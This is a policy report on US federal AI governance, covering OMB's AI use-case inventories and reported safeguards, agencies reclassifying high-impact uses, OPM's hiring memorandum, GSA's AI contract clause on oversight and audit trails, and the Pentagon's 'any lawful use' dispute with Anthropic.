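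The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including summarising a long report, unless a particular use is high-impact. If a caseworker uses an AI office assistant to summarise medical evidence and nobody recognises this as high-impact, the public may see only a general entry for summarising documents.

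### Reported safeguards

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, counts agencies' answers about each safeguard for the 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
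| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

OMB required answers only for fully deployed uses, so a missing answer does not mean that an agency skipped the practice. The better denominator is the roughly 128 uses that have an answer. About a third of those had completed testing, and one in eight had an appeal process. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required information. It counted safeguards "in process" as missing, which is reasonable for a system already in use, although agencies were not in violation before April.

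The file also seems to leave out later work. VA reported in April that all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses complied, twice the number the file lists as tested across the whole government.

OMB's form has a larger gap on human control. It covers operator training, appeals and whether there is "an appropriate fail-safe", but not who reviews the system's output, how much time they have or how often they change the result. An agency can answer every question without disclosing whether a caseworker decides each claim or a manager only watches the error rate.

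### Extensions, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

Many agencies could not meet the original deadline of December 1, 2024. OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, after agencies cited independent evaluations and impact assessments among their difficulties. Since the final 2024 inventory listed 351 consequential uses, the extensions probably covered more than half of them. OMB replaced the memorandum before the extensions ran out, and the new deadline gave these systems another four months.

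FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3, 2026. The Labor Department said it had applied all the practices and had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet them. VA filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed uses and took four others out of deployment, which exempted them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed it had not finished the independent review or the monitoring plan. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

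Other agencies reclassified some uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for both of its deployed high-impact uses, which involved Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions removed the duty to complete the practices just as it came due, though they may have been correct, since an office assistant often has little influence on consequential decisions.

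The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had neither posted updates nor answered FedScoop. A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days. Even so, agencies had a year's notice, and many of the practices dated from March 2024.

DHS published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for high-impact uses. However, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, had moved a license-plate tool back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the practices, but ICE had been operating this tool since September 2025 and did not explain the change.

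ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", a high-impact tool it had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. It is unclear whether the deadline caused this. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop described one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's chief AI officer waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. The National Archives planned to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to The National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025).

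Agencies may have issued few waivers because they found the practices manageable, or because officials decided instead that uses were not high-impact. After such a decision, none of the practices apply, whereas a waiver may excuse only one and has to be renewed every year.

### Three uses from entry to oversight

VA uses AI to help review colonoscopy results. It classified this use as high-impact, and this is one of the 90 uses for which it completed the safeguard fields in April. This follows the process as written, but the fields do not cover whether a doctor forms an opinion before or after seeing the software's result. Friedler told FedScoop that the 2025 inventory had less detail than the 2024 one about how VA manages risk, which made her less confident in the care VA was taking. She acknowledged that VA might be taking the same care and publishing less about it.

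The record for ICE's Mobile Fortify is worse. Agents use this app to photograph a person and compare the face or fingerprints with government records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE started using the app in May 2025 and classified it as high-impact. An early 2026 version of ICE's entry, reproduced on the website DHS AI Explorer, lists testing, the impact assessment, independent review, the fail-safe and the appeal process as in progress. ICE wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment.

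The AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify* lists a report from October 2025 that the app gave two different wrong identities for a detained woman in Oregon. ICE had not established a process for contesting a match. It also had no direct contract with NEC, which supplied the technology, because it got access through Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency. ICE stated that it had not tested or evaluated the underlying models itself. Even if DHS had completed every safeguard by July 2026, agents would have used the app for more than a year without them.

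The Justice Department's PATTERN tool predicts how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Brookings notes that it has previously been linked to decisions on eligibility for early release. One office in the department listed what appears to be this tool as high-impact, while another listed it as not high-impact. The inventory gives no details of safeguards, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone checks the scores or how a prisoner could contest one.

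### How classification decides which rules apply

In the 2025 inventory, agencies exempted 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact by finding that they were not. Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision.

DHS often used this option. Its January inventory listed 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. The second group included ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that extracts information from records such as warrants to help officers find people for immigration enforcement. DHS reasoned that the tool's output is limited to standardised address data and is not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. But an address can determine which home officers visit, even if an officer makes the final decision.

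Agencies do not apply the test for high-impact AI consistently, even within the same department and under the same memorandum. Brookings found that ICE exempted uses whose output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while CBP marked similar uses as high-impact and noted that the output was not the "sole basis". FedScoop found that most agencies had adopted OMB's definition in their compliance plans but differed in how thoroughly they planned to apply it.

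Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had considered consequential in 2024, 175 remained high-impact under the new definition and 32 did not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them AI that helps FBI field offices triage threats. Agencies justified more than half of these 32 changes by saying that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses, which agencies had not considered consequential in 2024, became high-impact.

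Friedler thinks the test is technically unsound, because high-impact AI usually informs a person within a larger process. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. But her test would also cover many minor tools, and agencies would probably object to testing every search function. The 2024 wording, "control or significantly influence", was narrower than her test but broader than the one she criticizes.

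Reclassification can also remove information from public view. In July, CBP decided that its mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. It gave no justification for the decision, although OMB requires one.

### The hiring memorandum of August 2026

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, applied the test to recruitment in a memorandum to agencies on August 27, 2026. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes decisions about federal employment. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM nevertheless concluded that AI is usually not high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before making an offer or analyse hiring metrics.

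OPM says that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI-assisted work, because these steps "supply the decision's own justification". OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, which is consistent with OMB's memorandum.

OPM also had a practical reason. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that avoiding AI might be making hiring slower and worse. The memorandum states that agencies may still use AI they classify as high-impact.

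Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluations. An AI tool can summarise a candidate's record and recommend for or against hiring them, which is likely to influence the decision heavily. Under OPM's reading, the agency does not have to apply the minimum practices to such a tool.

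Suppose 600 people apply for a job, software scores them all, and a personnel specialist reads the 50 files with the highest scores. The specialist may well make an independent judgment about those 50, but nobody has reviewed the other 550, so the score is the main reason for rejecting them. Under a strict reading of OPM's own test, this use would be high-impact. But an agency that considers only how it chooses among the finalists could conclude that it is not.

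OPM's approach is also circular. The exemption is based on the assumption that officials review the AI's work independently, but an exempt agency does not have to train them, test the tool or monitor its results. It might therefore not notice if its specialists started accepting nearly every recommendation.

In January 2026, ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score applicants' résumés while it was still testing the tool and assessing its impact. It labelled the tool high-impact and had retired it by July. Under OPM's advice, another agency could adopt a similar tool without testing or an impact assessment if it judged its officials' review to be independent.

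### AI in the evaluation of bids

Agencies can also use AI to help choose suppliers. As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how they could use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Industry representatives and lawyers wanted the council in charge of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to set standards.

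OMB's use memorandum may still apply. A contract award has legal and financial effects on the bidders, so an agency that relies mainly on an AI score could arguably be making a high-impact use of AI. But the agency itself would decide whether the use is high-impact, and the official who signs the award could claim to have reviewed the bids independently. The ordinary purchasing rules require agencies to evaluate bids on the criteria in the solicitation, but without a specific rule on AI, the regulation doesn't settle whether an agency must tell bidders that software scored their proposals, or how much of a proposal an official must read.

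### Audits and enforcement

OMB confirmed to Government Executive that it is the only office to which agencies must report their AI uses. It relies largely on what agencies choose to disclose. The chief AI officer at VA and the chief information officer at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can suspend or terminate uses that lack the minimum safeguards.

GAO examined agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), a GAO review in February 2026 found that DHS's new inventory contained the required information, but the entries gave little detail about how well its immigration enforcement tools worked. An agency can therefore pass an audit of its inventory by filling in the required fields, even if a safeguard is unfinished.

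The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although Congress had made publication mandatory in 2022. In May, GAO criticised the agency for "not consistently" following the reporting requirements. In September, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

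The inspector general also disputed how the agency classified a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for the pilot in January and had left the pilot out of its inventory. Managers said the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general thought it met OMB's definition. The agency accepted all six of the report's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general can only recommend changes, and will close the recommendations when the agency provides evidence that it has acted.

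The memoranda set no penalty, so an agency that ignores them mainly risks bad publicity, a critical audit and questions from Congress. FedScoop's accounts of the April deadline mention no consequences for the agencies that missed it, including DHS. Anex-Ries asked what had been happening in the meantime with the uses that lacked safeguard information.

In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported an Agriculture Department IT official's view that even a willing agency may lack the staff to comply. An OMB memorandum can require human review but cannot fund the hiring of reviewers. However, the department had marked only four of its 162 AI uses as high-impact, so the memorandum required human oversight for very few of them.

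## The General Services Administration's contract clause for AI

OMB told agencies that their AI contracts must ensure compliance with the minimum practices, but it left the wording to them. GSA has since written terms, clause 552.239-7001, that many agencies will use because they order software through GSA's standing contracts. The clause went through two public drafts, in March and June 2026, and took effect on October 19. It is mostly about protecting government data, and companies argued mainly over data ownership, foreign software and political bias. But the drafts also dealt with what officials can see of an AI system's work, whether the seller may limit how they use it, and when they can stop it.

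### From AI in general to language models

GSA published the first draft of the clause on March 6 in a notice about its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts for commercial goods and services. GSA changes the terms of these contracts together in a periodic "refresh" and lets companies comment on its plans. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for AI capabilities. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that companies objected to the clause's breadth, its ban on foreign AI components, the licence it gave the government and GSA's informal way of making a rule. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause.

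The second draft appeared in the Federal Register on June 17. It covered only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, and only when they process government data. This left out several kinds of systems agencies use in consequential decisions, such as face recognition and the model that predicts veterans' risk of suicide. The March draft would have given the oversight terms to an agency that used a GSA contract to buy a program that ranks benefit claims with conventional statistics. Under the later versions, that agency has to negotiate its own terms.

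The June draft also exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal sellers, asked GSA to extend this exemption to business software with built-in AI assistants in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the final clause instead covers document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. That should include the AI office assistant a caseworker uses to summarise medical evidence, which OMB's purchasing memorandum may miss.

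### How a deviation can come before a rule

GSA has an acquisition regulation, the GSAR, which supplements the Federal Acquisition Regulation. GSA can issue a class deviation from the GSAR before any formal rulemaking because a deviation does not change the codified text, and GSA uses it only to instruct its staff. A company takes on the new duties only when it signs a contract that contains them or agrees to add them to an existing contract.

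GSA was already using a deviation memorandum for the overhaul of its regulation. In the April version (GSA, 2026), GSA told contracting officers to apply changes to new solicitations and contracts from the effective date, let them start earlier, and gave them discretion over open solicitations and existing contracts. On September 28, GSA added the AI clause to the memorandum. Commenters had some warning, since GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), mentioned a deviation, formal rulemaking or both as possible next steps.

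According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another comment period but has set no dates. GSA took less than eight months to go from a first draft to a working clause, and a later administrator could withdraw the clause even faster. Contracts signed before a withdrawal would keep the clause's terms.

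### Tools for oversight and a record of steps

The March draft required the seller to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned in steps, looked up information or acted as an agent also had to summarise what it did between input and output, and show the summary in the output, an audit trail or, where applicable, the user interface. The summary had to include at least the actions and decision points, the model chosen for each task and why, and the sources retrieved, with direct links and relevant excerpts.

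Suppose the benefits agency buys an AI agent that collects a claimant's medical records, summarises them and drafts a recommendation. Under the March draft, a caseworker could see which records the agent had opened, read the passages it relied on and follow a link to the original. The draft describes oversight much more specifically than OMB's word "suitable" does.

The draft was vaguer about intervention, and did not say whether the agent must wait for approval before it acts, whether a caseworker must be able to reverse its actions, or whether an off switch would be enough. The record also has limits. An excerpt is easy to compare with its source, but a summary of the agent's reasoning is another output of the system and may omit or misdescribe the step that mattered. A list of retrieved documents also does not include the hospital letter that the agent never opened.

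The draft also did not require anyone to read the record. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes the seller's duty as enabling human oversight by government officials, so carrying out that oversight was up to the agency.

Pullin and colleagues list these requirements among the core terms that GSA did not change in its June revision. The government still needed a way to oversee and trace the system, and the LLM still had to be able to summarise its reasoning in a form that officials could audit. GSA added that sellers need not disclose source code, model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. An agency can trace a decision through the documents and steps behind it without seeing any of these.

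It is less certain whether the October clause contains the oversight paragraph, and in what words. Will describes the final terms on testing, suspension, notice and liability but does not mention this paragraph, and reports that GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. The paragraph probably survived in some form. GSA kept it in June while removing terms that companies disliked more, and none of the coalition's 26 numbered comments asked GSA to remove it, although the coalition complained in its introduction that many contractors cannot compel the disclosure of intermediate steps. This evidence is only circumstantial, and even a small edit could matter. If GSA put "reasonable efforts" before the duty to provide a means of oversight, as it did for factual accuracy, a seller whose supplier refused to disclose an agent's steps might have no further duty to the agency.

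The drafts also restricted the seller's own staff, another group who might catch errors. The March draft allowed them to review government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents, and required a log of each access. This protects claimants' medical records, but AI companies also have staff read some conversations to find misuse and faults. The coalition pointed out that the June text did not settle whether human review for safety or quality was still allowed, even at the government's request. The final clause gives providers of hosting, support, security and maintenance access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Under that wording, a security team could probably investigate an attack, but routinely reading conversations for misuse would be harder to justify.

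### Refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose

Two terms in the March draft would have reduced the seller's control over its product. One would have licensed the government to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, wording close to the "any lawful use" that the Pentagon demanded in its dispute with Anthropic. The other would have prohibited the system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the "discretionary policies" of the seller or its supplier.

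GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A company could lift limits set by a written usage policy, a filter on requests or standing instructions without altering the weights, but not limits set by training. A model trained to refuse a request would presumably keep refusing it, and it was unclear from the draft whether the seller would then be in breach.

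There is a reasonable case for terms like these. Officials, unlike software companies, answer to elected leaders and courts, and an agency cannot plan a public service around rules that a supplier may change at will. But the terms give control to the officials who direct the system, and those officials may want less human review. Suppose a model developer forbids customers to deny benefits with its model unless a person reviews each denial. A benefits agency could have ignored that condition under the March draft, which took precedence over a seller's policies. OMB's memorandum would still have required "suitable" oversight, but an agency that neglected this oversight might have kept its licence, because breaching an OMB memorandum doesn't clearly make a use unlawful.

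GSA removed both terms in June. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available model features needed to fulfil it. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. According to Will, neither term returned in October.

The clause still overrides a seller's usage policy wherever the two conflict, and GSA made explicit in the final version that this covers contractors' policies, terms of service and the agreements users accept by clicking or browsing. Since June, however, the clause has no longer expressly banned refusals, so a developer's requirement of human review has a better chance of surviving in a federal contract than it had in March, unless the contracting officer negotiates it away.

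### Notice, testing and suspension

The terms on monitoring the system changed less, as the table shows. Decommissioning costs are the costs of taking a system out of use.

| Term | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use | LLM products that the government buys, including document and productivity tools |
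| Weaker guardrails | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | Same, or as soon as practicable if the change is unplanned or a security emergency | Notice within seven days, for material changes |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time, with the government's own undisclosed benchmarks | Same, but the government must explain any action it takes over bias | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |
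| Suspension | Until the seller resolves performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Accuracy and ideology | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | A duty to ensure that the LLM follows them | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | Seller pays, with no cap | Seller pays up to a cap set in each contract, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Seller pays up to 25% of the affected order |

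A guardrail is a limit on a model's behavior, such as an instruction not to give a medical diagnosis. The seller must report a change that weakens guardrails within seven days of identifying it, so an agency may use the changed model for some time before it knows. The coalition objected that a contractor who builds on another company's model may learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. It proposed requiring contractors to report what they know or could reasonably discover. This would protect honest contractors but leave the agency uninformed whenever the developer didn't disclose a change.

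Access to the new model is more useful than notice alone. Under the March draft, a seller had to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new model alongside the existing model for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The benefits agency could rerun several hundred old claims on both models and see which recommendations changed. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the final clause as combining notice, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, so GSA seems to have kept the idea of access before a change.

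Government testing gives agencies part of what they need for OMB's minimum practices. The March and June drafts also required sellers to supply, on request, information for OMB's required impact assessment. But the automated tests examine the model, not the office that uses it. They could show that the agent recommends denial too often for one kind of illness, but not that caseworkers approve 99% of its recommendations within a minute.

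The government's right to suspend use became stronger in October, because it no longer needs a performance problem to justify a suspension. An agency can always tell its staff to stop using a program, but under the clause the seller has agreed to this, which should make it harder for the seller to treat the suspension as a breach. Suspension is the least precise of the human roles because it stops the whole system. An agency that has reassigned the staff who used to process claims by hand may be unable to handle the backlog from even a week's suspension.

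### "Unbiased AI principles"

The same clause also contained a norm against ideological bias in AI models, which is very different from human oversight. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, was meant to stop agencies from buying AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". In memorandum M-26-04, issued that December, OMB set documentation and disclosure duties for AI contractors and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring. GSA then turned the policy into contract terms. Human oversight had also entered the clause through an OMB memorandum on AI.

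The principles in the March draft required an AI system to be truthful, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. They also required it to be neutral and nonpartisan, without favoring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Sellers had to make commercial efforts to comply. In June GSA removed the diversity example and the reference to efforts, so sellers had to guarantee the result. Pullin and colleagues thought this was the only area where the June draft was stricter, and warned sellers whose suppliers moderate content to check how their models handle politically sensitive questions. A refusal might still have counted as a failure of neutrality even if it no longer broke an express ban.

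The penalties suggest that GSA took the unbiased AI principles more seriously than the requirement to provide oversight tools. In both drafts, violating those principles was the only breach that made a seller liable for decommissioning costs. A seller that failed to provide the tools faced the ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

The final clause keeps much less of this. It drops the list of principles and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Sellers must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Under the terms on documentation and testing, the government can still ask how a seller tests for compliance with the principles, although the clause no longer lists them, and can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

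*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the changes. The title comes from Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University. She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in a contract, and noted that GSA could not abandon it entirely while the executive order remained in force. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted models tested for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a company over particular views. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official might still try to coerce a vendor, though with less room to do so than before.

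Whoever controls a standard clause can use it to give caseworkers a record of an agent's steps or to press a developer about its model's answers on contested questions. Either way, the seller must sign or lose the sale. The original wording on ideology lasted less than seven months, partly because it was hard to test. An audit trail is much easier to test for, so a clause requiring one may last longer.

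### Who commented, and what changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes submissions from Palantir, Nvidia, Microsoft and trade associations. The advocacy groups Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn sent a joint letter. Tillipman made her proposal at a public listening session in July.

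| Request or objection | Source | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bind companies that handle government data, whoever built the model | Nvidia | Largely adopted |
| Leave out AI that contractors use internally | Coalition | Adopted, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
| Replace the absolute duty of truthfulness with one of effort | Coalition | Adopted |
| Set a standard cap on decommissioning costs | Coalition | Adopted, at 25% of the order |
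| Limit the 72-hour duty to report breaches | Coalition | Partly adopted: only material violations |
| Exempt business software with AI features | Coalition | Rejected |
| Protect records that reveal how the government works | Tillipman | Adopted in similar words |
| Concern about the unbiased AI principles | Advocacy groups, coalition | Mostly removed |
| Withdraw the clause | Palantir | Rejected |

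Palantir argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule, and that a company offering other developers' models on its platform could not take responsibility for how those models behave. GSA went ahead but narrowed the duties that pass to suppliers. Nvidia's main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The publishers of these models may never receive government data or know that a federal contractor uses their work. Nvidia cited a July letter defending such models, signed by more than 230 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

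A match between a request and the final text doesn't prove that the request caused the change, since several groups often asked for the same thing. Still, most of the changes went in the direction sellers wanted, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict. The advocacy groups did best on the unbiased AI principles, where they and the companies had the same complaint. Despite the companies' expertise and numbers, GSA refused two important requests from them, to withdraw the clause and to exempt business software.

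Human oversight was a minor issue for the coalition, whose longest complaints were about intellectual property and duties that depend on model developers' cooperation. This may explain why the paragraph was still there in June. Companies that build AI agents already need logs to fix their own products, so supplying a summary of steps may take little extra work, whereas giving up ownership of their methods could seriously harm their business.

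### Which contracts and companies the clause binds

The clause applies to new GSA contracts for LLM products. According to Alston & Bird, GSA intended the June draft for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule and OASIS+. The clause does not cover contracts that agencies sign on their own outside GSA. Will reports that companies warned they might look for government business outside GSA.

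GSA adds the clause to existing Schedule contracts through a mass modification, a single change sent to every contract holder. In April, when GSA still planned to add the clause in its 32nd refresh, Bradley (2026) explained that holders would have 60 days to accept the change or risk losing their contracts. GSA later scheduled the clause for the 34th refresh, on November 6. If the same 60 days apply, holders would have until early January 2027 to accept.

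GSA also drafted the clause to have no effect if only the contractor uses an LLM, on its own internal systems, or if the government neither needs nor uses the product's LLM features. The clause therefore usually doesn't apply to a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot, even if officials later base a decision on the report.

GSA revised the flow-down terms in every version. The March version made the main contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, including companies with no contract of their own. The June version set separate terms for four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the provider of the finished product. The October version passes duties only to subcontractors that work on the design, development, deployment, operation or monitoring of the LLM and handle government data.

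Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data" makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives a claimant's file cannot leak it. It works less well for oversight, because the developer may be the only company that can make a model record its steps or explain a change in its guardrails. If a contractor runs that model on its own servers, no government data reaches the developer, and the developer has no obligations under the clause. The main contractor remains responsible and must make best efforts to vet its subcontractors. The coalition reports that the major LLM companies do not negotiate their standard terms or certify compliance for individual customers. A contractor could log the documents it gave the model and the actions its own software took, which would cover much of what a caseworker needs, but it might have no record of the model's reasoning in between.

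The coalition suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading AI companies and publish a list of approved models. Small contractors would then no longer have to demand concessions from companies many times their size. This approach would also concentrate the bargaining in a few negotiations between GSA and the largest sellers, and outsiders would see less of it than they would in a public comment process.

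### OneGov prices and the government's leverage

GSA already negotiates prices with software makers for the whole government through a program called OneGov. Some large AI companies have sold to agencies through it for almost nothing. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI offered each agency a year of the business version of ChatGPT for $1.

A buyer can usually demand terms because the seller wants its money. At $1 per agency, a seller that refuses the clause gives up almost no immediate revenue. It does lose the chance to train thousands of officials on its product and charge agencies more later, which may well be worth a good deal. The government's leverage therefore depends on how much the company values future sales, and it weakens as staff come to rely on the product. When a discount ends, the agency has to pay the new price or move its work. The June draft's data portability terms required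 sellers to let agencies export their data in standard formats. An agency that can move elsewhere can credibly threaten to suspend use.

Low prices also reduce the penalty. GSA capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so the seller would owe at most 25 cents on a $1 introductory order. The cap would be higher for larger orders with paid extras.

Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports that a small Maryland firm agreed to OneGov discounts on licenses and pilots until September 30, 2028. A small seller probably depends more on federal customers than a large one does and is less able to refuse their terms. It is also less able to get terms from the developer of any outside model it uses.

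### Private buyers

Sellers might build an audit trail with links to sources once for all their customers, including private ones. Other terms encourage separate versions for government. The coalition argued that the June duty to correct a model's bias and factual errors would, if read literally, require a separate government version of each commercial model. GSA's softer final wording makes that less likely.

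Private buyers could also copy the text. Zava advises companies to borrow the clause's structure at their next contract renewal, especially the link between notice of a new model and the chance to test it. This is one practitioner's advice, written less than six weeks after the clause took effect, and it doesn't show that any buyer or seller has adopted the terms. Zava also cautions readers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. If federal contractors cannot get the largest AI companies to change their standard terms, as the coalition reports, a hospital or a regional insurer will probably find it no easier.

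## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and its dispute with Anthropic

GSA dropped the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" from its draft clause in June 2026, but the Pentagon had already ordered similar wording into its own AI contracts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted to keep two limits on military use, and in March the Pentagon excluded it from defense work. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the exclusion was lawful. The government used its purchasing power in this dispute to remove a seller's limits on what officials could delegate to AI.

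### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified projects after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for these customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude would identify a target by itself, determine that the conditions for an attack exist and launch the weapon.

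Anthropic enforced both bans only by contract. It had no technical means of blocking a use, and it could not see how the military used Claude, so the military could have broken the bans without Anthropic finding out. At the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic could not build the limit on autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer replied that this was not yet possible because the model would need to detect whether a person was involved in the decision, Courthouse News reports.

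### The January instruction

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two bans.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every seller. His AI strategy memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. It also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) interprets the second instruction as covering both contract terms and the safeguards that companies build into their models.

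A seller that accepts the term can no longer forbid a use that the law permits. The remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which the Pentagon interprets.

### What the law and the Pentagon's own rule require

The Pentagon's main rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a system that then selects its own targets. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

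The directive's "appropriate" is about as vague as "suitable" in OMB's memorandum. The directive is also internal policy, so a use that violates it isn't necessarily unlawful, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic's ban would have stayed in force after such a change. The law of armed conflict would still apply too, but while it requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, it does not expressly require a person to approve each attack.

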